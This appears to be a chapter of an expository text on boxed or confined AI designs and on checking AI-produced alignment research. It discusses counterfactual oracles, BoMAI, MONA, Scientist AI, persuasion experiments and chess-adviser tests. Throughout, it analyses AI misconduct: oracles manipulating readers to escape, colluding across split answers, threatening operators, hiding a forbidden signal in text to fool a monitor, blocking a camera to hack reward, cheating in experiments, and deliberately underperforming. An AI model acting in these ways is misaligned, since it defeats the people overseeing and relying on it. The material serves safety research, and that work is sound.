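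## Designs that give the system nothing to gain outside the box

Nobody can prove what a company will earn next year or which research project will succeed, so a proof checker is no help with such questions. For these questions, some researchers have tried to design systems that have no reason to interfere with the world outside the box. Safety then depends on the system's goals rather than on a limit to its ability, as it does with the mathematical oracle whose only goal is its score on the current problem.

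### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Confining an oracle does not stop it from influencing people through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle will always give an answer that frees it. Switching it off before anyone reads its answer would remove this motive, but would also remove its reason to answer well.

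The *counterfactual oracle* keeps a reason to answer well because people never see some of its answers. After the oracle has answered, one of two things happens:

- With a small probability, an *erasure event*, E, occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits until the true value is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
- Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

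If F is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's forecast, the reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(F, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it does not, and *S* is a *proper scoring rule*. This is a score whose expected value is highest when the forecast equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − *o*)², is a common example. If a company's profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability, a forecast of 6 has an expected squared error of 4. A forecast of 5 has an expected squared error of 5, and a forecast of 8 has one of 8.

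The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so its expected reward is

P(E) × E[*S*(F, *o*) | E].

The oracle cannot influence whether an erasure event occurs, so P(E) scales the reward without changing which forecast is best. That forecast is E(F | E), the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. In that world the answer cannot affect F or persuade anyone to open the box, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

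Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. When people read the forecast, a company's profit becomes

0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast).

Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast of its profit, and 4.2 + 0.6*x* if people read a forecast of *x*. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, people read the forecast, and the company earns 7.8. The forecast was accurate only for the case in which nobody read it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would instead answer 10.5, the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, and would raise the profit by 4.5 over what the company would have earned if nobody had read a forecast.

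Only one forecast can come true in this example, but a bank might fail if an oracle predicted its failure and survive if the oracle predicted its survival. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could choose either outcome and be right.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, to make the company forecasts, using feedback only from erasure events. Its squared error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones, because by the formula above even a perfect counterfactual forecast, once published, is too low by 30% of the profit it predicts. The experiment shows that the reward can train a network to make the intended kind of forecast. But the network did not represent the fact that people read its answers, so the experiment could not show whether the same reward would restrain an oracle that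 did.

The design works only for questions that an automatic system can grade. People who ask whether a medical treatment works must be prepared to test it when an erasure event occurs, without having seen the forecast. They must also not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it will forecast a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, and that answer will influence its own.

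Feedback is also scarce. If an erasure event occurs once in a hundred questions, getting 1,000 graded answers requires about 100,000 questions. Asking several questions at once helps because one erasure event can cover them all. The oracle's reward is then the sum of its scores.

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which is often what people want to know. A health ministry can get a useful warning by asking how many people will catch a disease if nobody acts on the answer. But an investor can't use the oracle to find out what a share price will be after the forecast is published.

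### Short answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. If the list contains only "yes" and "no", neither word is likely to get the oracle released. For longer answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that. In this model the oracle would still prefer to escape, but no answer on the list lets it. The protection comes mostly from limiting what the oracle can do, and it could fail if people overestimate how long a message must be to be dangerous.

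People read every answer and decide the reward afterwards, so this oracle can answer questions that no program can grade. A funder could give it a list of research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed. The funder would then pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which could be an entirely subjective judgement. The oracle should not be asked questions where naming an outcome makes it happen, such as which small company's shares will rise most this week.

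The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. If it also cared about later rewards, it could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led people to release it.

Using several oracles can bring back the same danger. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question whose answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses among 32 safe messages, but nobody has established that the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations are safe. If people cannot judge the first half until they have the second, both oracles' rewards depend on the combined message. Each oracle then does best by supplying half of a message that gets them both released, provided it expects the other to do the same. To prevent this, people have to divide the question into parts that they can verify separately, and settle one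 oracle's reward before they run the next.

### Boxed Myopic AI

Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) is also based on rewarding a system for each episode separately. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes it as a complete algorithm and proves theorems about it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed their agent to avoid a problem with reinforcement learning. An agent that understands where its reward comes from might get more of it by seizing the source than by doing its work. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of their paper, illustrates the problem with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its world, and would probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer.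 If it could then take over the world and keep control of that key, it would.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back some text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, and BoMAI receives 0 for each remaining step. The argument for safety is then short:

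1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. Those actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then the episode is over, and the operator has already given all its rewards.
4. Power in the outside world therefore cannot increase the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

The operator's job is to judge work that no program can grade. Cohen and colleagues do not count on the operator's vigilance for safety, whereas safety in Yudkowsky's role-plays depends on the gatekeeper's vigilance.

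BoMAI begins with no knowledge of the world, so it has to explore. Random exploration would be inefficient, and Cohen has remarked that a curious agent left to itself would have to try killing everyone, just to check whether this earned a reward. A second person, the *mentor*, therefore chooses the actions whenever BoMAI explores, for a whole episode at a time. BoMAI explores with probability

min(1, *η* × expected information gain),

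where *η* is a constant. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and it consults the mentor less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, even over infinitely many episodes.

They also prove that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If *V* is the expected reward in episode *i*, then with probability 1

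lim inf (*V*_BoMAI − *V*_mentor) ≥ 0 as *i* → ∞.

BoMAI's designers expect it to do far better than its human mentor, because it would draw every conclusion its observations allowed. An operator who supplied enough data about cancer might get a groundbreaking research proposal even if the mentor knew little about the disease. But the proof requires the true description of the world to be among BoMAI's hypotheses. BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world, along with many alternatives, so no real computer could run it.

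### What BoMAI might believe about its reward

The argument for safety also assumes that BoMAI has correctly learned how its reward works, and Cohen and colleagues worry that it might not. The operator types in a reward and the computer stores it, so BoMAI could conclude that its reward is either the number the operator typed or the number in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence perfectly. But a BoMAI that believed its reward was the stored number might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would change that number.

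To make this belief less likely, Cohen and colleagues penalise hypotheses that need a lot of memory. Each hypothesis is a *world-model*, a program that predicts what BoMAI will observe and what reward it will get. The program has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode. Its *prior weight*, which measures how plausible BoMAI considers it before seeing any evidence, is proportional to

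*β*^ℓ, where 0 < *β* < 1.

With *β* = 0.5, using ten extra memory cells during an episode makes a world-model 1,024 times less plausible. A program that predicts the typed reward can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is closed, then catch up on outside events between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized. A program in which the reward depends on what the operator does later has to work out those events during the episode, using penalized memory.

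Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their *Space Requirements Assumption* is that any sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one. They prove safety by showing that a severe enough penalty will probably, in the long run, exclude every world-model that needs more memory than the true one. By the assumption, any accurate world-model that remains is benign, so the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign world-models approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0.

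The assumption is plausible, since keeping track of a room and a city takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone. But approximating the room might save more memory than a crude model of the city uses. The assumption has to rule this out for every world-model above some level of accuracy. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that, among those that scored above the median, programs for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is weak support because none of those programs had to choose between two explanations of its own reward.

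The theorem also sets no limit on how long "eventually" takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe long before then, because the mentor could teach it that opening the door ends its reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems likely, but it is not part of the proof. A smaller *β* makes safety more probable in the long run, but it can also make the true world-model less plausible at the start, so BoMAI may need the mentor for longer.

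An earlier draft had a worse problem because it penalised computing time instead of memory. A reader pointed out that a world-model could avoid this penalty by using a table of predictions worked out in advance. The penalty would then have no effect until long after BoMAI had become extremely capable. Cohen agreed and changed the prior, so the published version penalises memory. Another reader objected to his describing the whole system as "benign", because it might still manipulate its operator. The published title uses "unambitious" instead.

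### An operator who can be convinced

BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside the room, but it does have a strong incentive to please the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would look for a *convincing* solution, and that a correct one would earn more reward only if the operator could tell the difference. They consider this manageable because operators would learn more about the subject from each faulty solution. They could then judge BoMAI's next proposal better, and could also ask it for the best argument against that proposal.

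This works if failures become visible and do little damage, as when a cancer drug fails in trials. It helps much less with a faulty method for aligning a stronger AI. BoMAI could propose such a method without planning any harm, because it was the most convincing answer.

Readers of the draft found other ways that pleasing the operator could go wrong. One imagined asking BoMAI whether a set of symptoms required emergency treatment. If the answer was yes, BoMAI would say no, because the operator would otherwise leave for hospital and BoMAI would lose the rest of its reward. A single reward for the whole episode, given whenever the operator chose to end it, would remove this incentive. Another reader concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen agreed, but thought people could make manipulation harder, for example by having a second person watch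 the operator and end the episode at any sign of trouble.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, even though its reward would not depend on whether the damage happened. They doubt that this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That defence relies on the operator recognising the threat, so it is less reassuring if the operator leaves the room believing something false.

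### Goals that differ from the reward

The most general objection to these designs is that a trained system may not have its reward as its goal. BoMAI searches for the actions that maximise reward, so reward is its goal by construction. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning instead tend to act in ways that earned reward in the past, and several different goals could lead them to do so. The agent that collected keys instead of opening chests is a simple example.

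Short-term reward could therefore produce a system with long-term goals. A network whose goal was to have power next year might do excellent work today, because bad work would lead its developers to retrain or replace it. It would earn the same rewards as a network whose only goal was to do today's task, so training would not favour either.

A counterfactual oracle with such a goal could answer ordinary questions honestly and save a manipulative answer for a question that mattered. If erasure events occur 1% of the time, that answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers. Training can correct only the kinds of answer that have already appeared in erasure events.

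*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of short-sighted, or myopic, training. The method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives a model to pursue certain long-term plans, but the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee the model has no such plans. For example, if developers succeed in giving a model a character, that character may lead it to do things that its rewards never encouraged. The paper cites Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020 because a model may learn to do some optimising of its own.

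Short-sighted training still offers some protection. It discourages any long-term plan that requires a model to give up reward now, so long-term goals can survive only if they rarely reduce the model's reward during training. Ordinary training over long episodes is riskier in this respect because it directly rewards planning ahead. The designs therefore reduce one source of dangerous goals, but the reward developers chose does not prove what the system's goals are. Unless developers can establish those goals in some other way, they still need to limit the system's ability or check its answers.

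### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, because a system can use the early steps to undermine the checks on later ones. BoMAI could do this within an episode, for instance by winning over its operator across hundreds of messages.

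Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA leaves out the later rewards and replaces them with a prediction. It trains the system to maximise, at each step,

*r*^I + *r*^A,

where *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. A system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. This also answers a common objection to myopic systems, that they could not design anything whose purpose lies in the future. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system with this objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to make the overseer approve of its current action.

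The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small tasks. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The results were similar across ten runs of each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, and they think this affected what it learned.

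In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide on the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without that knowledge.

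The researchers confirmed the difference by changing only the nationality in each application. This greatly reduced the ordinary model's score and had no effect on the MONA model's. This is a good test of what a system relies on because it doesn't depend on the system's own account. But the task is a less clear example of a model learning to evade a monitor, because the ordinary model hid nationality even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

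In the third task, a simple grid world, a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for two points. The fully myopic program pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

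The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the summary according to how that decision turned out, rather than according to the overseer's prediction. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. An overseer must therefore judge whether an action *seems* useful, without seeing what it leads to. Even a prediction market could reintroduce the problem, because its traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

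MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Developers have to make each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and that it couldn't do unacceptable damage, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

MONA's drawback is that a system will not learn good plans that its overseer cannot understand. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. A MONA system would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and propose it for much more capable ones. The method suits work in which people can recognise a good next step that they would not have thought of themselves, but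 work that depends on steps nobody can recognise as good will require better overseers.

### A system that only explains and predicts

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI* that would have no goals in the world at all. It would consist of a world-model that generates theories to explain the available data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. It would consider many theories at once, weighted by how probable each is given the data:

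P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories *T* of P(answer | question, *T*) × P(*T* | data).

Suppose one theory has a probability of 75% and implies a 2% chance that an experiment will cause serious harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 25% and implies a 60% chance. A system that used only the more probable theory would report a risk of 2%, while one that used both would report 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 60% = 16.5%. Like the first system, BoMAI uses only its most probable world-model to plan each episode.

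Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to speed up science, help people work out how to build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. This is attractive for a boxed research system because the guardrail only has to estimate risks, not do the research. Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computation should make a Scientist AI safer by bringing its estimates closer to the ideal calculation.

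Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The original proposal contains a research plan and mathematical arguments but no results from a trained system, so it does not show whether a neural network would learn only to make honest estimates. A network trained to predict could still learn a goal that differs from what its training rewarded, just as one trained to act could. Its forecasts could also change the events they describe, as in the company example, although people could again ask what would happen if nobody read the answer.

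Even a perfect predictor would be safe only if people used it as a predictor. A program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result and query it again. The predictor and the program together would be an agent with a long-term goal, although neither is one alone.

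## Work that only people can judge

A predictor with no goals and a short-sighted system with nothing to gain outside its box can both give bad advice. The amount of harm depends on whether people find the fault before they act on the advice.

### How people find out that an answer is wrong

Work falls roughly into four groups, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

| How people check it | Everyday example | Example from alignment research | Time to a verdict |
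|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical score | A program that should sort lists faster | A training method that should make a model obey fewer harmful requests on fixed tests | Minutes or hours |
| An experiment | A compound that should kill a bacterium | A claim that deleting one part of a network will stop it flattering users | Days to months |
| Expert reading | A new theory of inflation | An argument that a certain kind of training produces honest models | Weeks, and experts may disagree |
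| Waiting | A forecast of pension costs in 2050 | A plan for controlling systems far more capable than any that exist | Years |

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives an example of work that is easy to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A visitor cannot see whether it stores passwords safely, though, so even here the difficulty of checking depends on what people want to know.

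Expert reading is less reliable than its reputation, even when authors are not hostile. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

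Alignment research has examples in all four groups. Some parts of the field are much easier to evaluate than others, and the talk *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* treats this difference as central to whether people can hand the field over to AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the field includes important "fuzzy" tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. The question people most want answered, whether a method will keep a much stronger system under control, belongs in the last row because the direct test is to build the stronger system, and a bad result might be impossible to undo.

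### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One is that evaluation is easier than generation, which he calls a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he made this claim about "a lot of tasks that we care about", still including alignment research. Another reason is that his team's goal was modest, since they only had to align a system that could make more alignment progress than they could.

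*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk, gives the example of a large program written by a language model. A person will probably miss subtle bugs in it. But if a second model points out a possible bug, the person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano holds a similar view, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks it explains most of their disagreements about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, so delegation generally works and people can delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks buyers often don't know what to look for. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find faults he had never noticed and would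 have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that customers can't see. He expects AI-produced alignment research to have the same problem, though he still sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most of it.

The refrigerator is an anecdote, and one reader reported the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever design. A stronger example from the discussion shows that waiting for the outcome does not always reveal who did good work. A hundred people each make one part of an expensive product that they can launch only once, and it fails if any part fails. If it fails, the person who made one connector cannot tell whether the connector was to blame.

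The halting problem is also a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Defenders of delegation reply that people can send back any program they don't understand and ask for a clearer one. This is a good answer if the programmer is honest, but a hostile one would write a program that only looked clear. The defenders add that somebody else could point out the trick, and that such tricks are usually easy to recognise once pointed out. That seems right about the tricks that somebody finds, but people still need a reason to believe that nobody has missed one.

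A single research task can test both views. Suppose a confined system builds a lie detector, a program that reads another model's internal activity and flags when that model is lying. The system provides the code, a score of 98% on a test set, and an argument that the detector will still work on the next, more capable model.

Leike and Christiano's view fits most of this delivery. Researchers can test the detector on lies the boxed system has never seen. If a second system's critique is that the detector only reacts to negative sentences, they can reword the sentences and test this in an afternoon. Either check takes far less work than inventing the detector.

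The argument about the next model fits Wentworth's view. To check it, researchers have to imagine ways of lying that no current model uses, and they may not think of the important one. New test examples don't help, because they also come from current models. Researchers also can't assume that a small fault will do little harm. Cundy reports in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that training a model against a detector may make it honest or may backfire and leave 80% of its responses deceptive, and that the detector's accuracy is critical. The easily checked parts of the delivery are valuable, but a laboratory that wants to build a stronger model most needs to know about the part that is hard to check.

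### Research with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied the easiest kind of alignment research to check. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The rules barred agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model or using test questions.

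Three to five tests measured each failure. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root, so that an agent could not do well by neglecting one of the tests. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0.

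For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's result on an extra test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further study worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the failure in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were not equal. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Because the scores are noisy, the best of that many will usually be partly luck. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better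 than agents that chose their own.

Another experiment comes close to what proponents of a capability ceiling hope for, which is that a weaker system can help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to improve scores on the same audit that measured success, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit.

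A person who receives this kind of work from a boxed system doesn't have to follow its reasoning, but they need judgement to choose the tests. One test is not enough, because when the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. The method also doesn't help with failures that nobody has learned to measure, and the researchers warn that these may include new or rare failures in more capable models.

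### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that experts have to read to judge. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote them had spent months on the same questions, and they graded an agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answers because neither paper was public.

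The agent, again running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help. The authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Its first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' early approaches. But it gave up on them after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data, and abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. In one paper it concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of the kind could work. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw much the same failures, but the agent used up its budget in just over two days.

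The agent's built-in AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of changing its approach, and it gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools. The built-in reviewer was milder than the experts, usually calling the papers weak rejections. Since neither paper was good, it is unclear whether this reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

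Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. The lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. Still, the faults listed in the reviews are specific, and the AI reviewer found many of the same ones.

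Readers of a boxed system's research should therefore not take a long literature review, hundreds of experiments and plenty of caveats as signs of a good answer, because the rejected papers had all of these. It helps to ask what the system tried first and why it stopped. The graders had the advantage of having already worked on the question, but a laboratory that uses a boxed system instead of doing the research itself will have no such graders.

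### Advice that is built to persuade

If readers can't check advice directly, they have to rely partly on whether it convinces them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI convinces people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

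AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

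The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants largely could not tell accurate claims from false ones, and the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

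This suggests some simple precautions for people who consult a boxed system. They can limit the length and speed of its replies, and ask for its three best reasons instead of thirty. They can also have someone who hasn't read the argument check each claim separately. A limited system can still persuade people, since the debaters the AI matched under a limit moved opinions by 9.7 points. Delay also helps. Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

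Research reviewers have some advantages over these participants. They have weeks rather than 14 minutes, and they can run code. They also know they are reading an AI's work, which the participants were not told, but earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Expertise may help only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the participants were members of the public, and specialists might resist persuasion better.

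### Holding back, and looking good

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish several ways automated alignment research could fail. A scheming system might sabotage it. People and AI might find no solution and know that they had failed. Or the research might look compelling but contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if no system intends harm. Their paper concentrates on this last failure, which would leave people wrongly confident that the next system was aligned.

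The two 2026 experiments contain more evidence of poor judgement than of bad intentions. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved methods. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

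Careless and deliberate errors call for different checks. Suppose a system reports 200 experiments, and 10 of them are wrong because of careless mistakes. A reader who repeats 20 at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one bad result. If the system has instead falsified only the one experiment its conclusion depends on, the same reader has a 10% chance of finding it. To catch deliberate errors like this, the reader would do better to start with the results that matter most to the conclusion.

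A system could also deliberately do worse than it can. Evaluators reported in 2025 that some models gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as preventing their release. In another 2025 exercise, one team trained models to hide an ability and a second team tried to identify those models. Studying the models' answers was not a reliable way to identify them, but training them on correct answers usually brought the ability back.

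Training a system not to hold back requires correct answers. When work can be scored, developers can keep rewarding better results, and a system that holds back will tend to stop. For open-ended research, they can reward only what their experts admire, so the same training may teach the system to impress the experts. Unpublished papers offer a partial solution. A laboratory could mix questions that its researchers have already answered privately with questions they have not answered, and compare the quality of the system's results. This would show whether the system can do good research when experts know what good research looks like, unless it can tell which questions are tests.

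### Practising with untrustworthy chess advisers

In chess, machines are already far better than people, and the result of the game shows whether the advice was good. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study advice from a superior system that may be hostile. A player receives advice from a chess program that is trying to make the player either win or lose. The player knows how likely each is, but not which kind of program is giving the advice. The hostile program has to suggest moves that look good but lose later, while the friendly one has to suggest good moves that a weaker player will trust.

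Miller and colleagues wanted to train the player and both advisers together, then find out when the player started ignoring advice. A player that stopped listening whenever the chance of a friendly adviser fell below 40% would be worse news for people handling a powerful oracle than one that stopped only below 20%. To test whether advice had any effect, the researchers would have the player choose a move first, then let it switch only to a move that the adviser had proposed.

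They illustrate the problem with a prize behind one of *N* doors. If the adviser is friendly with probability *p*, its advice is worth following when *p* is above 1/*N*. With ten doors and a 20% chance of a friendly adviser, following the advice wins 20% of the time. Choosing one of the other nine doors wins about 9% of the time, because a hostile adviser never points to the prize. Similarly, a player in a hopeless position may be right to follow advice from someone who is probably an enemy. Developers who believe they are about to lose a dangerous race could reason the same way. Following advice can therefore be a good decision even when the advice is not trustworthy.

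A second game tests whether an adviser can earn trust. The player opens two doors, one after the other, with advice before each. One door hides a great prize and another a small one. A friendly adviser reveals the great prize first. A hostile adviser never would, because its later advice could not do enough harm to outweigh that prize. If the first piece of advice leads to the great prize, the player therefore knows that the adviser is friendly.

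Now add a trap that works only on the second door and costs more than the great prize is worth. With invented numbers, let the great prize be worth 100, the small prize 10, and the trap −200. A hostile adviser can now afford to give away the 100 in order to cause the loss of 200. If it does, the first prize tells the player nothing, and the second piece of advice is worth following only if

10*p* > 200(1 − *p*),

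which requires *p* to be above about 95%. A boxed system's good record on small problems has the same weakness as evidence. It is worth more if the next decision could not do much more harm than the earlier answers did good.

Volunteers later tried the idea with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes a first game, in November 2023, in which a player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. One game cannot measure how often deception works, and the deceivers lacked the enormous advantage in skill that the 2020 proposal calls for. One useful point from the discussion was that a chess game usually has only a few critical positions, so a deceiver can give honest advice almost everywhere else. A research report with one false step could be just as hard to distrust.

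Miller and colleagues themselves warn that developers who outwit a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a powerful general one. Unlike the hardest alignment questions, chess also gives a clear result within hours.

### Asking again, and asking an opponent

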